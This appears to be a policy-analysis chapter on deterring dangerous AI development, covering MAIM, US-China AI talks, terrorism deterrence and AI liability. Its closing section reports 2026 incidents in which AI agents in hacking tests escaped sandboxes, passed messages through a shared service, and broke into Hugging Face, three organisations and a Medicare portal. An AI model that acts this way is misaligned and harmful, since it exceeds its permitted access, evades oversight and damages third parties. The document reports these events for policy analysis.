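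Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage, also writing in Kreps and colleagues, disagree about whether a faster race is more dangerous. Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI when states can't tell what their rivals have, so a fast and open race might be more stable than a slow one. Brundage thinks speed is the problem, because competitors cut corners and a state that thinks its nuclear deterrent is about to fail may feel it has to strike first. Fearon's logic supports Brundage, since a fast race can produce a larger shift in power before anyone has time to respond. Openness would help at any speed, but states in a race tend to hide their work.

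### Deterrence or racing?

Deterrence may still be safer than racing, as *Against racing to AGI* argues with a table of scores. The paper first gives the scores as a supporter of racing might see them. Two countries that both hold back get 3 each, and two that both race get 2 each. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. With these scores, racing is the better choice whatever the other country does. The paper then lowers the score for a joint race from 2 to 1, because racing makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, and the score for racing alone from 4 to 3, because a lead might not bring domination.

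The paper concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is correct but slightly misleading, because under the revised scores a country still never does worse by racing. If the other country holds back, it gets 3 either way, and if the other races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Even a slight suspicion that the other will race therefore makes racing the better choice. The threat of sabotage could give countries a reason to hold back. If it lowered the score for racing alone from 3 to 2, holding back would be better as long as a country thought the other was less than 50% likely to race. The paper warns that the scores are meant only to rank the outcomes, so the 50% is an illustration, but for restraint to be the better choice, something must still make racing alone worse than joint restraint.

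The paper leaves open whether deterrence or a race carries the greater risk of nuclear escalation, and describes deterrence as a temporary measure that could buy time. It also explains how covert sabotage might stop working and leave only missiles. A large project could use thousands of AI systems to find and fix its software flaws, and better surveillance could catch human saboteurs. Even a partial loss of covert sabotage could make deterrence unstable, because one frightened state without good enough hackers would have no mild option left. In the paper's example, a developer begins to hide its most advanced work, and a rival wrongly concludes that the work is going on in a particular data centre. The rival considers firing missiles at the data centre to keep its threat credible.

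That scenario is a serious problem for MAIM because AI is likely to weaken its milder threats, such as cyberattacks, first. The systems that rivals most want to stop may be very good at blocking those attacks.

### Restraint, resilience and riding it out

Mazarr would replace the threat of sabotage with a plan he calls Resilient Equilibrium, in which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. They would also watch each other's progress closely, and the United States would keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. The most important part is resilience, which includes dispersing and hardening AI facilities, protecting power and water systems, and preparing society to keep functioning during attacks and accidents.

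Mazarr thinks MAIM misreads the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to get away with a first strike. That is fair, but the promise not to attack faces Fearon's commitment problem, since a state that expected to lose everything would break it. Mazarr accepts that promises alone wouldn't be enough between countries that trust each other so little. His other measures are meant to make the promise matter less, because a country that can't suddenly lose has little reason to attack.

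Mazarr therefore wants owners to hide, disperse and harden data centres, while Hendrycks and colleagues want large ones to stay exposed so that rivals can stop a dangerous project. Which advice is better depends on how superintelligence arrives. If it comes in many small steps, as Mazarr expects, hardening protects against panicky attacks and has little downside. If it comes suddenly, hardening could protect a project that everyone else needed to stop.

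*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, RAND, 2026) also starts from the Cold War. In nuclear planning, a country rides out an attack if it absorbs the blow and can still respond. The strategy would prepare the United States to do much the same with AI, by making its AI industry more resilient and by developing ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons as they appear. Its aim is to keep a rival's success from becoming an American disaster, even if the rival gets there first, rather than to win the race or slow it.

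If this strategy worked, it would weaken the commitment problem, because a country that could survive losing the lead would have less to gain from a preventive war. It would not stop a rival from building a system that escaped control. A rival could also mistake the strategy for preparations for dominance, since a programme to counter every AI-enabled weapon would include defences that might look like a shield for attack. American missile defences have alarmed Russia in this way, and Russia has since developed a nuclear-powered torpedo that those defences couldn't stop.

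A country may not lose much by arriving second. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) compares AI competition to a marathon that begins where the sprint to advanced AI ends. The winner of the sprint gains benefits over many years, minus the damage its AI systems cause. For example, a leader that gains 100 a year and loses 60 to accidents and disruption nets 40. A more careful country that starts three years later, gains 80 and loses 20 nets 60, and its total overtakes the leader's nine years after the leader started. Governments that believed this would feel much less pressure to attack. But the argument holds only if the leader can't use its head start to settle the contest by force, which advocates of MAIM doubt.

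In his chapter, Mueller groups the ways of preventing attacks on AI projects into protection, threats and reassurance. He considers retaliation in kind a weak threat, because a state that is losing the race might gladly lose its own AI industry in exchange for destroying the leader's more valuable one. Protection must cover many kinds of target, because an attacker can choose whichever is left exposed. His examples of reassurance include joint research, openness about AI projects and even leaving American data centres deliberately vulnerable, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose. He expects reassurance between the United States and China to be difficult for now, because each side will notice whatever confirms its suspicions and give actions more weight than words.

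Some writers would use threats of force to uphold an agreement instead of a standoff. In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs. He wrote that governments should track every advanced chip sold and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even in a country that hadn't signed and even at some risk of nuclear war. Unlike MAIM, a treaty would set the limit in advance, apply it to everyone and let inspectors check compliance, so an attack would punish a known violation instead of a suspected one. The hardest case is a nuclear power that refuses to sign, because the threat would be no more believable than under MAIM. *Against racing to AGI* also supports enforceable agreements and argues that enforcement would have to be very strong and respond to quite small violations, but it reports few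 concrete proposals beyond severe economic sanctions.

### Where American and Chinese contacts stand

Neither a ban nor an agreed escalation ladder is close, but the US and Chinese governments have begun to talk. Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue about AI at their Beijing summit in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it.

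After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while Beijing called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Trump uses "super intelligence" as a name for all AI, so the American title doesn't mean the talks are about the systems that worry Hendrycks and colleagues.

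On 10 November, Bessent said the two countries were still setting up the channel. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes him as saying that they also expected to share good practice on testing advanced models before release. The next session was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from the Taiwanese news site udn.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said the next day that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*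 (2026), Xi called on both countries to guard jointly against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. Three days before the meeting, the United States had tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese users, and Beijing objected.

A US-China military working group on crisis communication also met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), and the two presidents agreed to draw up an action plan on strategic stability. The military talks may matter more to deterrence than the AI dialogue, since the officers who attend would have to interpret an attack on a data centre.

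An incident channel could help if an AI system escaped and attacked computers in the other country, because its owner could quickly explain that nobody had ordered the attack. This would work only if the other government believed the explanation, which a real attacker could also give. The channel would help less with sabotage, because a government that had secretly corrupted a rival's training run would be unlikely to report it. The published descriptions of the dialogue cover risks, benefits, testing and warnings, but not red lines for AI projects or limits on sabotage.

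The two governments may also have little to report. Lee and Hedlin argue in a Project Syndicate essay, *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, that AI companies in neither country now supply the information the channel would need. No American federal law specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and the main federal testing centre has an annual budget of $15 million, against almost $90 million for its British counterpart. China's government has far more power over its companies, but it splits AI supervision among several agencies and has no specialised central body for AI safety. Until that changes, either government could learn of a serious incident at one of its own laboratories from the other side's spies.

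## Does deterrence work against terrorists and other non-state actors?

The United States and China can threaten each other because each has cities, armies and an economy to lose. A terrorist group may have none of these, and Hendrycks and colleagues do not claim that MAIM would stop one. They think mutual sabotage can constrain what states intend to do. They consider terrorist groups and small pariah states, which they call rogue actors, less predictable, so they want governments to limit what those actors are able to do. MAIM depends on these limits, because they say it works only if dangerous AI capabilities stay with rational actors.

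Sabotage would also have little to hit, because a group that stole or downloaded a finished model could run it on rented computers.

### People whom threats may not reach

Terrorists have little that others can threaten, and they may hide their part in an attack. Some accept death, and a few may want the catastrophe itself. A threat of general ruin gives those few no reason to stop.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. Aum had plenty to lose. It was a legally recognised religious organisation with property, businesses and thousands of followers, in a country with capable police and the death penalty. By most accounts, its leaders ordered the attack partly because they expected a police raid, so the prospect of punishment may have hastened it. Japan has since executed 13 members, including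 the founder. The attack did not kill more people mainly because Aum lacked skill. Its sarin was impure, and its earlier attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin are not known to have killed anyone.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom imagines that physicists had found a way for people without special skills to make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could not keep the method secret for long or remove all the glass from the world. Among billions of people, some would destroy a city out of hatred or delusion, to extort money, or just to see what happened. He calls people who would act in ways that destroy civilisation, even if it would badly harm them too, the "apocalyptic residual".

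The number of such people needed to cause a catastrophe depends on the weapon. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, he expects civilisation would probably end within a few years.

His argument can be put as a formula. If a fraction q of people belong to the residual and N people are able to carry out the attack, the chance that at least one of them wants to is

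1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual. In the table, q is exactly one in a million, and it is assumed that threats could dissuade nine in ten of these people.

| People able to carry out the attack | Nobody dissuaded | Nine in ten dissuaded |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 63% | 10% |
| 10 million | almost 100% | 63% |
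| 100 million | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Dissuading nine in ten would-be attackers does as much good as cutting the number of capable people by a factor of ten. That helps a lot while few people have the capability, but hardly at all once it is common. Dissuading that many may also be impossible, since the people in Bostrom's residual accept terrible costs. He concludes that deterrence would be inadequate for a sufficiently destructive technology even if the police were certain to catch every perpetrator.

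He also estimates that halving the residual would cut the risk from such a technology by only 5 or 10%. Nobody knows whether a new weapon would let one person kill a million people or everyone alive, so the number of attackers needed for a global disaster is uncertain by several powers of ten. Halving the residual helps only if that number falls between the old and new totals. A factor of two covers about 0.3 of a power of ten, which is 6% of a range five powers wide.

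If one person in a million could not be deterred, that would be about 8,000 people worldwide, but nobody has measured the real number. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. No technology so far has met his definition. The argument does establish that having a small number of people whom nobody can deter can be safe only while very few of them can do great harm.

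### What has deterred terrorists

Most terrorists want something short of the end of civilisation, and Trager and Zagorcheva (2005) argue in *Deterring Terrorism* that deterrence can work on them. The Bush administration took the opposite view after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Sceptics had argued that terrorists are irrational, are willing to die and have no "return address" for retaliation. Trager and Zagorcheva reply that terrorist groups, if not all their members, usually rank their goals and choose tactics that serve them. Many groups operate from known areas, as al-Qaeda did in Afghanistan. Even when a state can't find a group's members, it can set back their cause by helping the government they are fighting.

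The hardest problem for deterrence is that some terrorists are willing to die, so proponents of deterrence look to the other people involved. A large attack also needs financiers, recruiters and suppliers. Many of them value their money and freedom more than the cause, so a state that reliably hunts down financiers after an attack may frighten off future ones. States that sponsor terrorism are even easier to find. They can expect a response that grows with the scale of the attack, so even a state that backs small attacks has reason to avoid backing large ones.

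Timing also matters, because a smaller punishment can deter a plotter early on, when success is still unlikely. A plotter will stop if the expected punishment exceeds the value of success multiplied by its probability. Suppose success is worth 100. On the last day, with an 80% chance of success, the expected punishment must exceed 80. At the start, when the chance is perhaps 5%, it only has to exceed 5. Preparations can last years, and those for the September 2001 attacks took about five. Trager and Zagorcheva therefore want states to punish early steps, although these are often the hardest to detect.

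Deterrence by denial can work on any group, because an attack that is likely to fail doesn't advance anyone's cause. Al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania in 1998 partly because they were less well protected than American buildings in the Middle East. Trager and Zagorcheva think this shows that protection reduces the incentive for terrorism, since terrorists who could easily hit their preferred targets would have had more reason to attack. They disagree with critics who took the bombings as proof that protection only moves attacks elsewhere.

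For the most committed groups, they recommend threatening the group's political goal. Their main case is the Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF), which was fighting the Philippine government for a separate state in the south and had cooperated with al-Qaeda and its regional ally, Jemaah Islamiah. The United States had little stake in that conflict. After September 2001, it threatened to put the MILF on its list of terrorist organisations, which would have made it harder for the group to raise money abroad. The MILF valued what it stood to lose more than its alliance with al-Qaeda, and in November 2002 it promised to help arrest about 100 suspected members of al-Qaeda and Jemaah Islamiah. It later gave the Philippine army intelligence on other militants.

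This is one case, and much of the bargaining was secret. Trager and Zagorcheva admit that they can only speculate about how much the threats contributed to the peace talks. In another of their examples, Hezbollah agreed in 1996 to stop attacking targets inside Israel, and Israel agreed not to attack Lebanese civilians. They judged that the agreement had generally held, but within a year of their article Hezbollah and Israel were at war. Bargains of this kind seem to limit violence for a time without ending the conflict.

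They also accept that nobody can deter a group whose members will run any risk and whose goals leave nothing to bargain over. They say that, from the American point of view, only parts of al-Qaeda fit this description. Such a group may go quiet to prepare a bigger attack, and a government could mistake the pause for successful deterrence.

### What carries over to AI

Deterrence by threatening political goals also applies well to AI catastrophes. A movement that hopes to govern a territory would gain nothing from a pandemic that killed its own supporters, and starting one would end any prospect of recognition. It might well use AI for propaganda, fraud or hacking, but the most destructive uses would defeat its purpose. This is a strong reason to expect most existing terrorist groups not to attempt them.

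Pressure on the people around an attacker is less effective against AI-assisted plots. This pressure works because a large attack has needed many people, any of whom might get scared or talk to the police. If an AI system can do the work of a chemist or a programmer, the plot needs one fewer person, and the threat of prison does not deter an AI system whose users have removed its safeguards. At the extreme, a lone attacker would have no financier to threaten and no accomplice to inform on them. Trager and Zagorcheva find few undeterrable groups, but Bostrom's argument requires only that some individuals be undeterrable, and AI may make those individuals matter more.

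Whether an attacker can be punished early depends on where they get the AI. As the GTG-1002 case suggests, a company can trace misuse of a model it runs itself, but not of one people have downloaded. Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to verify customers' identities before giving them access to dangerous biological capabilities, which a virologist might legitimately need. They expect this to deter some people and to let companies cut off those who try to get around the safeguards.

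Denial has mixed prospects. Defenders can use the same AI tools as attackers to make hacking harder, but a pathogen can do harm without reaching a guarded site. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* is pessimistic about relying on defensive technology because biological weapons look much easier to make than to defend against. Stockpiling masks, detecting outbreaks early and producing vaccines quickly would still reduce the harm, making an attack less attractive to anyone who wants a particular result from it.

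### How available is the capability?

Any estimate of the danger from non-state actors depends heavily on how much AI already helps them. Epoch AI has estimated that open models, which anyone can download, lag the best closed ones by about four months. Such a short lag gives governments little time to prepare. It also makes it easier for a group that can't get past the safeguards on a leading model to wait for an open one. But an average lag in general ability is a poor guide to skill in any one field, such as laboratory biology.

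Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work that could also serve an attacker. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, eight weeks in a real laboratory. The tasks modelled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a virus that researchers commonly use to carry genes into cells. The participants had safety training but no protocols, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. All of them could use the internet, and 77, chosen at random, could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that screen for dangerous requests.

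Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, against 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, against 55% of the other group, a gap just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. When participants copied and assembled DNA, the models often gave them the wrong sequences and reagents. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

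Hendrycks and colleagues note that some AI systems without safeguards beat experts on virology benchmarks. But Hong and colleagues found that novices with access to such models still nearly always failed to complete the whole sequence. This result is better evidence than test scores and should temper fears based on them.

However, the trial is weak evidence that AI gives no help. So few people finished that it could have detected only a very large effect. With 5 successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed about 13 for a significant result on a standard test, so even a doubling of the success rate would not have been significant. Hong and colleagues later pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22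 steps the researchers tracked. If those ratios applied to a whole plot, which nobody has tested, the 5% chance of success in the earlier example would rise to about 7%, or to 13% at the top of the range, and the punishment needed to deter the plotter would rise in proportion.

The trial is a poor guide to what groups, or people using newer models, could do. Participants worked alone, whereas a group like Aum could recruit trained scientists and divide the work. The models are also more than a year old, and later ones may make fewer of the mistakes that held the novices back. If Epoch's four-month lag holds, anyone could have downloaded models of about the same general ability as those in the trial by the end of 2025.

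### Nonproliferation instead of deterrence

Nonproliferation means limiting what dangerous people can do. Hendrycks and colleagues propose three ways to do this for AI: controlling chips, guarding model weights, and building safeguards into the systems that the public uses. They don't expect any of these barriers to work perfectly, and they want them to overlap.

Their plan would treat chips much like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that recorded every advanced chip and its owner. Inspectors would check that the chips were where the records said, and chips could switch themselves off if they were moved to the wrong country. This could stop a terrorist group from training a frontier model, though such a group probably couldn't afford to train one anyway. It would do much less to stop a group from running a model that someone else had trained, because that takes far fewer chips.

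Guarding the weights is therefore more important. If ten companies hold models with the skills of an expert virologist, one theft or deliberate release from any of them is enough to spread those skills. Hendrycks and colleagues want countries to agree never to publish the weights of such models, since nobody can recall a file once copies have spread. They hope that rivals would cooperate out of self-interest, as the United States and Russia did after 1991 to secure Soviet nuclear and chemical weapons. The comparison is encouraging, but models are harder to guard than a stockpile that can be counted and locked up, because a thief can copy a model without removing it.

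If the weights do escape, governments can still control physical materials. Bostrom suggests that a small number of closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needed to own a synthesis machine. A person with a dangerous model would still have to get past a supplier. This works only where an attack needs something scarce. For a weapon made from common materials, he thinks that only policing able to stop nearly every attack in preparation would be enough. He illustrates this with a world where everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI checks the recordings for suspicious behaviour. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person each year, less than 1% of world output. He largely sets aside the objections, the most obvious being that a government could use such a system to make its own rule permanent.

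### Criminals and companies

Criminals are easier to deter than terrorists because most of them want money and the freedom to spend it. In May 2021 a ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline interrupted fuel supplies along the American east coast. The gang responsible, DarkSide, quickly announced that it only wanted money and had not meant to cause social problems. Within days, under American pressure, it said it had lost its servers and was shutting down. The Justice Department later recovered about half of the ransom. Researchers suspected that some of the gang's members soon resumed work under another name, so the pressure probably led them to choose less sensitive victims rather than give up crime.

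The same pattern is likely with AI. Gangs will probably use it for fraud and extortion, where profits are high and arrests are rare, particularly if they live in a country that tolerates them. They have little reason to attack on a scale that would wreck the banks and businesses they depend on. The greater danger is that a gang that steals a capable model may sell it to anyone who pays, including a buyer with very different aims. Governments could punish the sale of such a model much more severely than its theft.

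Companies are even easier to deter. They have offices and bank accounts, their directors want to avoid prison, and most companies have no wish to help terrorists. Hendrycks and colleagues propose punishing chip smugglers with fines, prosecution or a ban on future purchases. They also want the law to presume that developers are partly responsible if someone uses their AI to cause major harm, such as by making a weapon of mass destruction. Developers could then decide how best to prevent misuse, and would have a strong reason to keep improving their safeguards as attackers adapt.

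Suppose publishing a model's weights would earn a company $50 million, and there is a 2% chance that an attacker would use the model to do harm for which the company would owe $5 billion. The expected liability is $100 million, so the company should keep the weights private. If investigators could prove which model was used in only one attack in five, the expected liability would fall to $20 million, and the company would publish. A firm that runs its own model keeps records that help prove its part in an attack, while a firm that publishes the weights has no such records, so the more cautious firm may face greater liability.

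A court also has little power over a foreign developer with no assets in its country. Many Chinese companies publish their models, and only their own government can easily punish them for it. Other states would therefore have to deter that government, as they would a state sponsor of terrorism. But a sponsor chooses to help a particular group, while a government that lets its companies publish models makes them available to everyone, including attackers. Other governments would find it hard to threaten serious retaliation for that, at least before a disaster. An agreement that defined which models were too dangerous to publish would give them a specific rule to enforce.

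### Keeping thieves out and letting rivals in

Preventing theft conflicts with MAIM. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MIRI's governance researchers rate the risk of misuse as low in a world where threats of sabotage hold back AI development, and high in a world like today's, with light regulation and open release of capable models. But they add that a standoff based on such threats largely requires security that stops thieves and still lets rival states in.

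Hendrycks and colleagues believe that security can be strong enough to stop well-funded terrorists and disloyal employees without being strong enough to stop a superpower. They think that trying to keep out a superpower would take years and drive away foreign researchers. The gap between the two kinds of attacker is wide at present. If a gang can spend $1 million on breaking in and a state can spend $1 billion, any defence that costs between those amounts to defeat will stop the gang but not the state. AI could narrow the gap by helping the gang more, because a state already employs expert hackers and a gang does not. If AI multiplied the gang's effective resources by 100 and the state's by 10, the state's advantage would fall from 1,000 times to 100 times. The minimum defence needed to keep the gang out would also rise a hundredfold, and the developer would not know exactly how capable either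 attacker had become.

Hendrycks and colleagues list insiders recruited or extorted by a foreign state among the means of covert sabotage. They also fear that employees who believe in open technology might release a model, and they recommend vetting staff and limiting access to the weights. Those measures would also hinder foreign agents. Any weakness that a developer left for a rival state could also help a group that wanted to start a war, since the group might wreck a training run and let the rival take the blame.

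Developers could reduce the conflict by guarding the weights very closely and protecting the rest of a project less well. A thief wants the weights, while a rival government mainly wants to know what the project is for, which it might learn from staff messages, and to be able to stop it, which it might do by cutting off its power. But the quietest forms of sabotage, such as corrupting the weights during training, need access to the weights. Cutting off the power is harder to hide and is a more serious escalation, so better protection against terrorists would push rival states towards more provocative attacks.

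Inspections would let a rival see the project without breaking in, and the developer could then secure everything else. But if it did so thoroughly, a rival alarmed by the inspectors' findings would have only missiles left to use against the project.

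## Does threatening the developer prevent accidents?

Nobody decides to have an accident, so a threat can only influence the earlier decision to run the risk. In 1961, the United States accidentally dropped two hydrogen bombs on North Carolina, a risk it had taken by choosing to keep nuclear-armed bombers in the air around the clock. It ended those flights in 1968, after another bomber crashed in Greenland and scattered radioactive debris over the ice. AI developers make similar choices when they decide which research methods to use, how well to contain their systems and how closely to watch them.

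### Why expected sabotage might reduce the risk

Hendrycks and colleagues expect a standoff under MAIM to curtail "many loss of control scenarios", mainly by discouraging intelligence recursion. They think that with today's safeguards, people who started a full-speed recursion would probably lose control of it. Developers couldn't learn to control it by trial and error, because a failed test of the later stages might be catastrophic. Threats aimed at recursion might therefore push developers towards slower, better-supervised methods.

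Without such a threat, each state decides for itself how much risk is acceptable. Before the first atomic test, Manhattan Project scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance of this, and calculations suggested that the real risk was lower. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that officials afraid of losing an AI race would accept a risk of 10% or more, over 30,000 times Compton's limit.

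Some people inside the laboratories already think the danger is that large. Evan Hubinger, who is in charge of making Anthropic's systems safe, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than one in ten, according to Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*. A laboratory that carries on when its staff believe this has knowingly accepted the risk, and a threat might change that decision.

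The threat would also make the developer consider risks to other people that it might otherwise ignore. A state that gambles with everyone's safety tends to count mainly its own losses. If any capable rival might disable a project it found too dangerous, the developer would have to consider the rival's tolerance for risk as well as its own. A nervous rival makes the standoff unstable in other situations, but here it helps prevent an accident if the danger is real.

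Hendrycks and colleagues think people could lose control of AI in ways other than recursion. An individual might deliberately release a capable system without safeguards, or a society might hand over one decision after another until it could no longer manage without AI. In the last case, there would be no single project to sabotage and no obvious moment to object.

The rivals must also believe in the danger. According to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, doubted that Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks that American companies were debating. He suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up before they could "also feel the risks". Beijing has dismissed some American warnings as fearmongering, but in September 2026 it published a safety framework warning that AI could accelerate its own progress beyond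 human control. A government that doubted such warnings might still sabotage a rival to avoid domination, but it would be unlikely to risk a war to prevent an accident it didn't expect.

### A developer that thinks it is safe

Liability law also tries to prevent accidents, by making companies pay for the harm they cause and so giving them a reason to take precautions. In a 1947 case about a drifting barge, the American judge Learned Hand suggested that an owner was negligent for skipping a precaution that would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability. Liability encourages care only if the company foresees the risk and has enough money to pay. A firm worth $1 billion can't lose more than that, so liability gives it no more reason to prevent a $100 billion disaster than a $1 billion one.

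Suppose a developer could spend $200 million on monitoring that would cut the chance of a serious accident from 5% to 1%. The accident would cost $10 billion, and the developer would have to pay all of it. Monitoring would lower its expected accident costs by $400 million, so it should buy the monitoring. But if it underestimates the risk tenfold, it thinks monitoring would cut the chance from 0.5% to 0.1% and save it only $40 million, so it would not buy it. It would do so only if it had to pay more than $50 billion for an accident. A developer that judged the risk correctly but had only $2 billion would also not buy monitoring, because it would save at most $80 million.

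Rivals could get a developer that underestimates the risk of an accident to take precautions by threatening to sabotage it for lacking them, rather than for having an accident. Speed cameras similarly slow drivers who are sure they can handle the speed. If a developer without monitoring faced a 25% chance of an attack that would cost it $1 billion, its expected loss would be $250 million. It would buy monitoring that cost less than that, even if it thought an accident very unlikely.

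But the rivals would need to know whether the monitoring was running, and satellite photographs of a data centre can't show whether its alarms are switched on. If rivals attacked careful and careless developers equally often, the monitoring would again be worth only $40 million to the developer. This is another reason persuading a developer of the danger did more than threatening it in the earlier payoff model. A developer that believes in the danger has a reason to take precautions that outsiders can't check.

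### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could hack, with reduced safeguards and in an environment meant to have no internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the test's 898 tasks were ones that none of its models had ever solved. AI agents, which are copies of a model that can use software tools by themselves, got stuck on some of those 198 tasks. They exploited unknown flaws in a shared software service to reach the internet, and also used the service as a message board to share discoveries.

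From 11 July the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for solutions. Most of them already had the correct answer. Some had read the test's public code, and messages on the board claimed that a correct answer might not be enough to pass. OpenAI's version of the test didn't apply the stricter check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

OpenAI had monitored many of its main training runs, but not these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. In late May, one internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet, but the managers who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't grasp what this meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed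 or failed to act on. Fear of a heavy penalty might have made managers take the May warning more seriously, though it could also have made staff less willing to report it.

Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and disclosed on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during six of them. Claude had been told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the contractor that ran the test environment, knew this. In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real computer systems. Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release checks "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe.

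In an earlier intrusion, in June, OpenAI agents gained unauthorised access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. They nearly reached private medical records, according to Channel 4 News' *Comparing 2026 AI race to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis*. OpenAI discovered this only in August and told the Australian government in September. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, phoned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to complain.

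A threat against recursion would probably not have prevented these accidents. Anthropic's breaches and the attack on Hugging Face happened during tests of how dangerous the models were, which are themselves a precaution. Nobody at either company knowingly accepted the risk of a break-in, because they thought the test environments were closed. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came close to admitting that the summer's incidents were avoidable errors and argued that a slower pace would leave more resources for running things properly.

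Both companies then slowed down. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, one stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned run on hold. The two main reasons, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), were the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra, a model then unreleased, might reach the most dangerous level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules.

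Anthropic's pause lasted several weeks (Nolan, 2026). It followed the July disclosures and a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 again took unauthorised actions. Anthropic said it used the time to add live monitoring and strengthen its test environments (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

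Neither company mentioned a threat from a rival state among its reasons. They may have had unpublished reasons, and they were under pressure at home. American lawmakers introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act", which would require AI companies to be able to shut down their systems from a single point, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI bot's rogue attack rattles industry leaders, policymakers and consumers* (2026). Rival states came up mainly as an argument against slowing down, and President Trump said that only China would win if American laboratories slowed down.

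This shows that companies sometimes stop without being threatened, as the United States stopped its bomber flights after its own crashes. It doesn't show that threats of sabotage can't work, because no government seems to have drawn a red line that these tests crossed. The pauses covered only part of the work, and some of it soon resumed under new controls. An outside threat might matter more at that stage, when a company that wants to carry on also judges whether its repairs are good enough.

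### Haste, secrecy and interference

The United States kept bombers in the air in 1961, despite the higher risk of accidents, because the Air Force feared that Soviet missiles would destroy them on the ground. A developer that expects sabotage may similarly accept more risk to finish before its rivals are ready to strike.

Monitoring is one thing a threatened developer might cut. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it monitors, though the figure varies a lot between tasks. If computing power were the only limit, a project that took six months with monitoring would take five without it. A developer that feared an attack in the sixth month would be tempted to switch monitoring off.

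Hendrycks and Khoja count the cost of protection against sabotage as a benefit, because it leaves an aggressive developer with less money for research. But the developer decides which research to cut, and it may cut safety first if it is in a hurry. Some protections against sabotage could also make accidents less likely. Isolated networks, fewer internet connections and tighter control of model weights would hinder foreign hackers and make it harder for an AI agent to escape. OpenAI made changes of this kind after the July attack.

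Threats could also encourage secrecy, which does not make accidents less likely. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, and it identified all three incidents by the following day. If such an admission could lead a foreign government to sabotage the company, OpenAI would have had a strong reason to say as little as possible, and Anthropic might not have looked. Hendrycks and colleagues instead expect developers to become more open in order to reassure their rivals. They could be right if rivals rewarded honesty, but if rivals treated each reported accident as proof of recklessness, developers would soon stop reporting them.

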